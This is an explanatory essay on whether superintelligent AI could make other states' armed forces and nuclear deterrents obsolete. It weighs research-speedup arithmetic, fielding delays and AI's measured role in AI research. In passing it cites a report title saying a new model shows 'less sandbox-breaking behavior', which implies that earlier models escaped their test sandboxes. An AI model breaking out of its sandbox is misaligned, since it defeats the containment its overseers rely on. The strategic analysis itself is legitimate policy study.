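# Would superintelligent AI make other states' armed forces obsolete, and how would those states respond?

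## The claim and what it assumes

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system is publicly known to exist, though several large companies are openly trying to build one. If one of them succeeds, the state that can put the system to military use (the leader) will have to decide what to do with it. Every other government will want to know how useful its army, navy and missiles still are.

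Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on superintelligence safety at OpenAI, gave the starkest answer in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay released on June 4, 2024. In its chapter on war and rivalry, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that "pre-superintelligence militaries would become hopelessly outclassed" within years, and that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Kannegieter (2024), in an early critical reply, *AI Timelines and National Security*, noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. That financial interest doesn't make his prediction wrong.

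He argued that a superintelligence could run as billions of automated scientists and engineers, which would get through a century of military technology in under ten years. Robot factories would turn the designs into millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. A lead of one to three years could then matter as much as the gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He listed separate ways to counter nuclear forces: sensors that could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that could approach missiles undetected and sabotage them, and thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched.

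He was more confident in some of these claims than others, a distinction that people who quote him tend to omit. He wrote that it "seems clear" that ordinary armed forces would fall hopelessly behind, but only "seems likely" that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. He called it "plausible" that a lead of mere months might be enough, if AI progress were very rapid. He also conceded that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, though he thought a decisive advantage wouldn't require anything godlike.

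### Three meanings of "obsolete"

Writers on this subject often call the end state a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase that Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace complained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the phrase combines many different things. He's right, and the word "obsolete" also combines different things.

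If a country's army would lose any conventional war against the state with the most advanced AI, its tanks and aircraft are obsolete in the plainest sense. But the leading state still can't safely march on its capital if the country has nuclear missiles that would survive an attack. A country whose missiles would no longer survive, or no longer get through, is in much greater danger because it has nothing left to threaten the leading state with. A country may also be permanently behind, whether or not it is in danger today, because the leading state's AI keeps improving faster than its own.

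*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names two of these conditions. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear deterrents stay intact. Those adversaries are in the position of the country that would lose any conventional war. A "strategic monopoly" also upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the winner's mercy, like the country that has lost its deterrent.

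Their examples of subnuclear weapons are a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a state's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. They list other weapons that might bring a monopoly: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, the ability to pinpoint every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops a retaliatory strike. The word "subnuclear" describes only what a weapon does to the deterrent. A government whose power grid and hospitals had just gone dark might well still consider its nuclear options.

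That scheme has no name for falling behind permanently, because it concerns time rather than a particular weapon. Once AI systems do most AI research, the argument goes, whoever gets there first improves faster than everyone else, and the gap widens by itself. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that a sufficiently large lead would also let the leader interfere with its adversaries' AI projects. Aschenbrenner feared that being months behind might mean never catching up. But a state can be permanently behind and still be safe. North Korea has no prospect of matching the American economy or air force, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

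### The steps in the argument

To get from a clever machine to obsolete armed forces, four things have to hold:

1. AI greatly speeds up weapons research.
2. The leader builds the new weapons and learns to use them before rivals copy them.
3. The resulting gap wins conventional wars.
4. The gap also defeats nuclear retaliation.

If research doesn't speed up, the leader has better software and much the same weapons as before. Hacking is a partial exception because it needs no factory, and Aschenbrenner suggested that the first superintelligences might use it to shut down rival militaries before being widely deployed. But the drone armies and interceptor fleets he describes depend on faster research.

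Even if AI speeds up research, it may not speed up the fielding of new weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist, gives an example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In his example, an AI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, but somebody still has to set up the factories and production lines and settle a thousand small policy questions. The military then has to turn the technology into something its units can use, which takes thousands more decisions by people who want different things.

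Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is two years ahead in AI and both sides need five years to turn a design into a working force. The leader then has the new weapons to itself for two years, starting five years after the design. If the leader's bureaucracy takes seven years and the rival's takes five, the head start disappears. Theft shortens the lead further. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms and catch up, which counts against his own prediction, or at least against an American version of it. If rivals copy in time, everyone ends up with new and more expensive weapons, and nobody's forces are obsolete relative to anyone else's.

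If the weapons arrive on time but don't win conventional wars, the leader can't take much by force without sacrificing more than it would accept. Winter-Levy's examples are Vietnam and the Taliban, which both outlasted an opponent with clearly superior technology. Those wars were long attempts to impose a political order, so they are better evidence about occupation than about whether one army can defeat another. In this scenario, lagging states still have a reason to maintain ordinary armed forces.

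If every step holds except the defeat of nuclear retaliation, the result is subnuclear dominance. A nuclear-armed laggard would lose conventional battles, but its nuclear weapons would still deter the leader from seizing its capital. For a state with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf, the first three steps would be enough to make its armed forces obsolete.

The list splits into two branches after fielding, because a leader might be able to disarm a nuclear rival without being able to beat its army in the field. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues something like this. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that have always been too expensive to build on the necessary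 scale. Since this route doesn't require winning a conventional war, refuting the step about conventional war would not be enough to show that the nuclear deterrent survives.

A person can find each of the four steps likely and still think the full claim is more likely false than true, because the probabilities multiply. In a hypothetical example, someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would end up at about 51 percent for the first three and 41 percent for all four.

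The claim also assumes that the leader would use its advantage. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never launched a disarming attack. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate one. But Pimpale points out that a state able to win almost any war has enormous bargaining power even if it never attacks. Both points can be true, and neither gives a lagging state much basis for planning.

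The debate also needs limits on what anyone may assume about a machine that nobody has seen. Without them, it becomes what Fearon calls "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks; Fearon uses the term loosely enough to include superintelligence.) One side supposes that the AI hacks the enemy's nuclear command system. The other answers that the enemy can disconnect the system from outside networks. The first side then supposes that the AI brainwashes the officers who run it, and so on until there is nothing left to discuss. Fearon proposes starting from what no computer could do. A superintelligent AI could not break the laws of physics, predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in a private room, or reliably foresee the outcome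 of a complex, one-off event. He admits that these limits are loose, but they at least rule out treating "superintelligence" as an answer to every objection.

### Why nuclear weapons have restrained great powers

Disarming a nuclear rival is the most contested step. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one, using forces that survive it. As long as both sides have it, starting a nuclear war would be suicidal. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, describes how states maintain this capability. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so that no single attack is likely to destroy them all. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China, besides their other forces, drive some of their missiles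 around on large trucks.

Nuclear weapons were revolutionary partly because of their huge explosive power, but Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, stresses that they also let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first beating the enemy's army. In earlier centuries, a small country facing a determined great power needed a great-power ally to survive. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, about 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. America's thousands of extra warheads don't change that, and they haven't given Washington any noticeable ability to make the Kim regime give up its weapons programme.

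Fearon says that nuclear weapons turn serious conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches into auctions. A wrestler wins by being bigger, stronger or more skilful. In this auction, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the stakes can outbid a much stronger opponent. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet there are still firm limits on what America can make Russia do.

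None of this removes the danger. Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir all became nuclear flashpoints because the parties cared so much about them. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) distinguish deterrence (dissuading a rival from acting) from compellence (forcing it to act). In their reading, President Kennedy concluded during the Cuban Missile Crisis that a larger arsenal was of little use to him.

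Most specialists would agree with *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) that deterrence was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. But there was only one Cold War, so nobody can test whether the peace would have held without the threat of a second strike. Leaders on both sides also had moral reservations about nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner thinks the world relied too much on luck to come through. North Korea is a clearer case in one respect, because the imbalance in everything except nuclear weapons is so extreme.

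An attacker could take away a rival's second strike by destroying all its nuclear weapons before they launch, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever is launched. Specialists disagree about how completely the attack must succeed. Many academics hold that anything short of near-certain success is worthless, since even a tenth of the Russian arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long rested on a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is vastly better than losing twenty and that it makes sense to prepare to limit the losses. So whether an attack "defeats nuclear retaliation" is partly a technical question and partly a political judgement about what losses a leader would accept.

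### Who believes what

Aschenbrenner accepts the whole argument. So does a wider school that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. This school holds that the first state to build superintelligence could easily neutralise every opponent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take that prospect seriously enough to expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

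A second camp accepts that AI could bring large conventional advantages, but not that it would overcome nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani hold this view, though they caution that very fast AI progress could open dangerous gaps before defenders adapt. Fearon also holds it, and expects gains like those drones have already brought to Azerbaijan and Ukraine. Edward Geist of RAND takes the position further. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he argues that AI may help the side hiding its missiles more than the side looking for them.

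The remaining camp expects AI to spread slowly through the economy and armed forces, so it doubts that any state will gain a large enough lead for the later steps to matter. Some of its early evidence is out of date. Kannegieter argued in August 2024 that language models couldn't reason, and cited a set of abstract puzzles called ARC on which the best model scored 43 percent and humans averaged 84. By that December, OpenAI's o3 model had scored far above 43 percent. That result doesn't resolve the doubts about factories, procurement and training, because a model can solve the puzzles without any new weapons entering service.

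## How AI could speed up weapons research

Developing a new missile interceptor begins with theory, such as working out what kind of sensor could distinguish a warhead from a decoy. Engineers turn the theory into a design and simulate it. Then they build a prototype, test it, find the faults and redesign it, usually several times. Theory, design and simulation happen mostly in people's heads and on computers, so AI could speed them up a great deal. Building and testing prototypes is harder to speed up, because workers have to machine the parts, cast the rocket fuel and wait for it to harden, and a test flight needs a free range, suitable weather and a target to hit.

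Redesigning a weapon takes both analysis and physical testing. An AI might work out in an afternoon why a test failed, when a team of engineers would have needed a month, but engineers would still have to flight-test the new version. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. For example, engineers can heat a rocket motor to imitate years of storage, but they can only be sure this method works by checking the results against motors that have aged naturally.

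Good simulations reduce the need for tests. After the United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons underground in 1992, its laboratories maintained the arsenal using computer models and smaller experiments. But those models rely on data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, and no such data would exist for a really new weapon. Data on enemy equipment are even harder to get, because navies don't let rivals use their submarines to calibrate sensors.

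The balance between thinking and testing varies widely between fields. Codebreaking, for example, is nearly all thinking. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) recall that Britain's signals-intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The agency kept the method secret for years before outside researchers described it. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a capable enough AI could find such secrets without stealing any documents.

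Aerospace is in the middle. Pimpale, who expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, examined the reported spending of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent. Most of that pays for engineers and analysis, and the rest of that goes to propellant, test facilities and hardware. Finance, legal work and other overheads account for another 21 to 22 percent, nearly all of it desk work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent pays for making and launching the product, including welding, purchased parts, and quality and test engineering.

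Those figures alone don't reach tenfold, because even if AI made all the research and overheads free, the companies would still spend between a third and a half of what they spend now. Pimpale answers that suppliers' prices would fall too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and qualification testing, spread over very few units. He has a point about the research, but part of the testing involves shaking and freezing real hardware.

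These are also shares of spending, while a race depends on time. Waiting a month for a test range may cost little, but it still delays the weapon by a month.

### The arithmetic of a research lead

If research runs k times faster for t years while a rival keeps the old pace, the leader makes k × t years of ordinary progress and the rival makes t. The gap between them, in years of ordinary progress, is

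(k − 1) × t

If the leading state does research at ten times the old pace for two years, it completes 20 years' worth, while a rival working at the old pace completes 2, leaving a gap of 18 years. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century's worth of progress in military technology in under ten years implies roughly the same speedup.

But making the thinking ten times faster doesn't make the whole programme ten times faster. Let p be the share of the time that goes on work AI can speed up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. The whole programme then speeds up by

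1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. A programme might once have taken ten years, with six years of thinking and four of building and testing. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the six years shrink to about seven months but the four years remain, so the programme takes 4.6 years, about 2.2 times faster than before. If thinking had taken up nine and a half of the ten years, the programme would take 1.45 years, about 6.9 times faster. The table shows what happens to the 18-year gap, including if the AI's thinking took no time.

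| Share of time AI can speed up | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Gap after two years | Speed-up if thinking takes no time | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.3 years | 2.5 times | 3 years |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5.1 years | 5 times | 8 years |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 11.8 years | 20 times | 38 years |
| 100% | 10 times | 18 years | no limit | no limit |

If p is 60 percent, the 18-year gap shrinks to little more than two years, and even infinitely fast thinking would lengthen it by only about eight months. The gap therefore depends heavily on p, and nobody has published a good estimate of p for a real weapons programme.

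Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has run into Amdahl's law in its own work. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that Claude now writes so much of the company's code that human review has become the constraint. The Decoder reported that code output had grown eightfold, but that the real gain in productivity was unclear.

The formulas simplify real research, so the actual speed-up could be larger or smaller. AI might also shorten building and testing, if better simulations meant three test flights instead of six. If it halved the four years these take in the example, the programme would take 2.6 years and run 3.8 times faster. A rich state could also test several prototypes at the same time. But ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times the progress, because they duplicate each other's work and the easiest discoveries are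 made first. If the pace of research rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, a tenfold speed-up would take a hundred times as many.

The rival's research would probably speed up too. If the leader's research ran ten times faster and the rival's ran five times faster with slightly older AI, the gap after two years would be 10 years of research at the old pace, instead of 18.

### OpenAI's submarine example

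Pruet and colleagues apply this kind of arithmetic to submarines. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and in 2040 the last of them would not yet have been deployed. They calculate that undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires, which implies a retirement date of around 2080.

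The example assumes that the whole field runs ten times faster. If AI speeds up only the thinking tenfold, and thinking takes 60 percent of the time, ten years of research would bring sensing to the level expected in about 2052, when the submarines would be in mid-career. If thinking takes 95 percent of the time, sensing would reach the level expected in about 2099, still well past the submarines' retirement. The example does not show whether better sensors could find and follow enough submarines to matter.

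Undersea sensing probably belongs nearer the lower figure, because it depends heavily on materials and sea trials. One approach that Pruet and colleagues describe uses superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance and can be made into sensors that detect the faint magnetic disturbance caused by a metal hull. Superconductors work only when very cold, so one that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. As of February 2026, AI was beginning to show promise in the search for such a material, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. Even if AI correctly predicted one, somebody would still have to make the material, build a sensor from it and test the sensor at sea.

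The tenfold figure is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues think the case for faster science gets stronger every day, but they concede that there are "very few measurements" of AI's impact on science and no sound way to project it, even though their company has a commercial interest in the impact being large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that the data needed to track AI's effects are not keeping up with the technology.

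Spending on AI is easier to measure than its effect on weapons research. The US Defense Department expected to spend about $140 billion on research, development, testing and evaluation in 2025. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, and Pruet and colleagues say that the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on AI infrastructure a year later. They conclude that governments will get a research tool built by an effort comparable in scale to their own defence research. The spending figures don't show whether the tool will speed up that research tenfold or by a fifth.

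### How far AI has sped up AI research

AI's role in research is best documented in AI research itself, which ought to be a favourable case because nearly all the work happens on computers. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, and none of it was fully autonomous.

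Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The rise is steep, but Claude did the grading. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Even if the grades are fair, the index measures only who does the work. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to an AI and finish its next model only slightly sooner if the remaining tasks were the bottleneck.

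Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company could attribute to AI, according to an unofficial summary by jc-aiwiki. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, released in September, Anthropic rated the model well below its human researchers and called the acceleration "in line with current trends".

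METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

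By November METR had a higher estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, about 1.9 times and possibly up to three times, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic still maintained that its model had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disputes this.

For military purposes, the size of the speedup matters more than the threshold. A research programme that ran 1.9 times faster for two years would gain 1.8 years on a rival at the old pace, and one that ran three times faster would gain four years. A laboratory that depends on wind tunnels and flight tests would probably gain less from the same models. The estimated speedup is far short of tenfold, but it comes from the models of autumn 2026, and Aschenbrenner's claim is about superintelligence. The share of work that Claude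 leads also rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so an estimate from November may soon be out of date.

### Results in mathematics, biology and engineering

AI has produced impressive results in other fields, but it is hard to tell from them how much it would speed up weapons research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means it rewrote the proof so that a computer can check every step. This took speed and care, but it produced no new theorem, because Andrew Wiles had already proved this one in the 1990s.

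Anthropic also says that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. One involved a calculation from 2003 that had been too laborious for anyone to finish, and the model completed it largely on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the claims hold up, they are good evidence that AI can do difficult theory. But these problems involve almost no physical work, because the calculation can be checked without building anything.

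Pimpale's example from biology is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of proteins. A prediction can save a laboratory months of work on a single protein. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. AI can replace many experiments where such an archive exists, but for an unfamiliar rocket fuel or a new type of undersea sensor, researchers would first have to collect the data.

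Test scores are rising fast too. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent in September, compared with 24.7 percent for the version released three months earlier, according to company figures that R&D World reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar jump on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. These gains would make less difference in a laboratory that spends most of its week waiting for samples.

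The closest example to a weapons programme is a project in which Fable 5.2 worked with Diode, a circuit-board company, to design three consumer devices: a home voice-assistant hub, a USB conference speaker and a portable virtual pet. An article on the Israeli news site ynet, *אנת'רופיק השיקה שני מודלים חדשים שמדאיגים גם את המפתחים שלהם*, reports that the model chose the components, designed the boards and cases, and wrote the software. Diode made the boards, and human engineers tested and assembled the devices with guidance from Claude. Anthropic says all three worked without electrical corrections after manufacture.

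Getting a circuit board right first time avoids a round of redesign, which is one way AI could shorten the slow part of a programme. But these are small consumer devices made from familiar parts, and Anthropic didn't compare the time taken with that of a human team. There appears to be no public measurement of any speed-up in weapons research itself. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such figures secret, so the lack of published figures is weak evidence either way.

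### The case for slow effects

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects spread gradually as those of electricity did. In a passage that Pruet and colleagues quote, they warn that AI might even slow science down. If AI can make good predictions with a wrong theory, researchers have less reason to look for a better one, and a field could keep the wrong theory while its forecasts improve. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, put the Earth at the centre of the universe, but it predicted the movements of the planets well enough for astronomers to keep using it for over a thousand years.

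Other doubters point out that scientific progress per unit of effort has fallen even as the number of papers has grown, so more papers from machines might not bring proportionally more progress either. These doubters also cite basic weaknesses in the models, but that argument is riskier because the models are changing quickly.

Optimists think AI could help with the overload by connecting results from fields whose specialists never read each other's work, continuously rechecking old findings, and automating more of the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to evaluation. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of compressing the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, the same tenfold rate as in OpenAI's submarine example. So far this is still an ambition, though some early results are promising.

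The worry about wrong theories matters less for weapons than for science in general, because an engineer who wants an interceptor to hit its target can work with a poor explanation if its predictions are accurate. Wrong theories become a problem when a design goes beyond the conditions in which their predictions have proved accurate, as a revolutionary weapon would. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the prospect of mouse-sized saboteur drones and oceans full of new sensors than that of cheaper, better versions of existing missiles.

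The slow view would also weaken if AI could do the physical work. Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says that speeding up laboratory research depends on AI being able to act in the physical world. The company reports that Fable 5.2 can control robots well enough to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and that it beat most purpose-built robot-control systems on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Robots that ran experiments day and night would shorten the years of building and testing that otherwise limit the overall speedup under Amdahl's law, though rocket fuel would still need time to harden.

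Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky AI", a possibility between gradual improvement and a sudden jump, in which AI has extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. This is quite likely in military research because hacking and codebreaking involve very little waiting for physical processes, so a leading state's advantage would probably appear there years before it appeared in submarine detection or missile defence.

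## From a design to a fielded force, and how long a lead lasts

Once an AI has designed a better missile interceptor, a state still has to make thousands of them. Its factories need tools and raw materials, and some materials come from very few places. The United States, for example, has long relied on a single domestic producer of ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient in most solid rocket fuel. Officials have to find the money, sign contracts and certify the interceptor as safe. The army has to train crews and mechanics and rewrite its doctrine, the agreed way of fighting, around the new weapon. Fielding time is the time from having a capable AI to having weapons in service with troops who can use them.

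Small drones have the shortest fielding times. In July 2025 the Pentagon unveiled LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that an Arizona company had modelled on Iran's Shahed, and by December it had a squadron of them in the Middle East. When Russian jammers start to defeat a drone, Ukrainian workshops alter its radio or software within weeks.

Missiles take much longer. The current version of the American Patriot interceptor entered service in 2016, over a decade after development began. In January 2026 its maker, Lockheed Martin, agreed to raise output from about 600 a year to 2,000 under a framework that lasts seven years, even though the missile needs no new design.

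SpaceX announced its Starlink satellite network in January 2015, launched the first large batch of satellites in May 2019 and opened the service to public testers in October 2020. The process took nearly six years even though SpaceX owned the rockets. Submarines take even longer to develop and build. The US Navy began early development of the Columbia class in 2011 and expects the first boat to go on patrol around the start of the 2030s.

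Some of this delay is a choice. The US Navy started its Polaris programme in late 1956 and had a submarine on patrol with nuclear missiles by November 1960. It saved time by taking an attack submarine already under construction and inserting a missile section. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office calculated that major American weapons programmes now take almost twelve years on average to deliver a first capability. A frightened government could probably cut several years from that without AI.

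### Robots that build robots

Aschenbrenner expected AI to overcome slow factories by running them and filling them with robots, which would build more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, estimated how fast this could happen. At first AI would direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar think that with today's physical technology and AI doing all the mental work, the robots and their factories could double about once a year. Tiny machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, but nobody has built such machines.

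There is some early evidence for the first stage. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. The test uses sixty photographs of three IKEA builds, so the result is still far from showing that AI could handle a rocket-motor plant.

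Doubling every year is extraordinarily fast for an economy, but it may be slow for an arms race. Increasing production from 2,000 interceptors a year to a million would take about nine doublings. If AI-directed workers had already raised output tenfold, the robots would still need between five and six years to supply the rest. Cheaper, simpler interceptors would shorten the wait. But the supply from mines, power stations and chip factories limits how fast robots can build more robots, and using robots to assemble missiles leaves fewer to do that. A leading state that needed missiles quickly would therefore have to stop expanding its robot workforce early.

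It also matters who starts with more robots. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024 and the United States for about 6 percent, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security outlet. If those shares are a fair guide to each side's starting stock, the United States would need just over three doublings to match China's. If its stock doubled every year, that would require a head start of more than three years. If it doubled every six weeks, a half-year head start would multiply its stock about twentyfold, and China's initial advantage would hardly matter.

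### Weapons without factories

Software avoids nearly all of this. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. An attacker could start using such a tool within days.

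Military networks are harder targets than browsers. An air-defence system may run secret software on machines with no internet connection, so getting in can take months of spying or an agent inside the base. A cyberweapon also tends to lose its value once the victim has seen it and fixed the flaw. Even so, the leading state could use its best cyber tools early and without warning.

### Why some armed forces adopt faster

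Two armies can buy the same invention and get very different results. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the outcome depends on how much money an innovation needs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. An expensive weapon that fits existing habits spreads quickly among rich states, while a cheap one that requires a new way of fighting favours young or flexible organisations, even poor ones. When an innovation needs a lot of both money and change, few states manage it and the first mover's advantage lasts. Aircraft carriers needed both, and although Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, the American and Japanese navies reorganised themselves more fully around carriers and overtook it.

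AI could fall into more than one of these groups. Training the best model is very expensive, while running a downloaded one is fairly cheap. Using AI to draft paperwork changes little, but letting it command drones would threaten the jobs and status of many officers. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's effect on armed forces will depend mainly on how well they assimilate it. He compares an army that can't assimilate AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also doubts that AGI would automatically bring power.

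Even an army that wants the weapon may be unable to make it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have become so complex that a rival gains much less than people expect from stealing the plans. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads and firms' routines. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to match Britain's revolutionary battleship HMS Dreadnought. China spent far longer trying to match the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive espionage, and had particular trouble with the engines.

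Their argument suggests that rivals would need years to copy an AI-designed aircraft, which favours the leader. But it is based on what human engineers find hard. A rival that soon has equally capable AI could use it to fill the gaps in the stolen plans, although its factory workers would still need practice. Simple weapons are also much easier to copy than fighters, as the Pentagon showed with its Shahed lookalike.

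### The Pentagon's rush and a Chinese ship

The American armed forces are trying to adopt AI faster. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said that the Pentagon historically used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). On January 9, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued a strategy with the motto "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to make the latest AI models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. He also set up a board that meets monthly to waive rules that slow adoption, and launched a project to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

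The order for chatbots has had quick results. The department said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, within five months, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*. Weapons and command systems will probably take longer. The new board can waive only rules that Congress hasn't written into law, and *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's Naval Postgraduate School paper, notes that the 30-day target applies alongside binding provisions of the 2026 defence act. The opinion article on China's robots says that military certification of a model can take over a year.

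There is also a gap between a working prototype and a system that troops can trust. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck there because they lack clean data, clear lines of authority and connections to old equipment. Most of the systems also need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut at once.

An incident in the spring of 2026 showed what can happen when a military uses AI before establishing that it can be trusted. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) revealed that, during the war with Iran, units across the US military received a report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning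 almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at a special operations command had given a chatbot the ship's manifest and some intercepted signals, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a formal intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board before officials rechecked the evidence and stopped the operation, in an episode that one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war".

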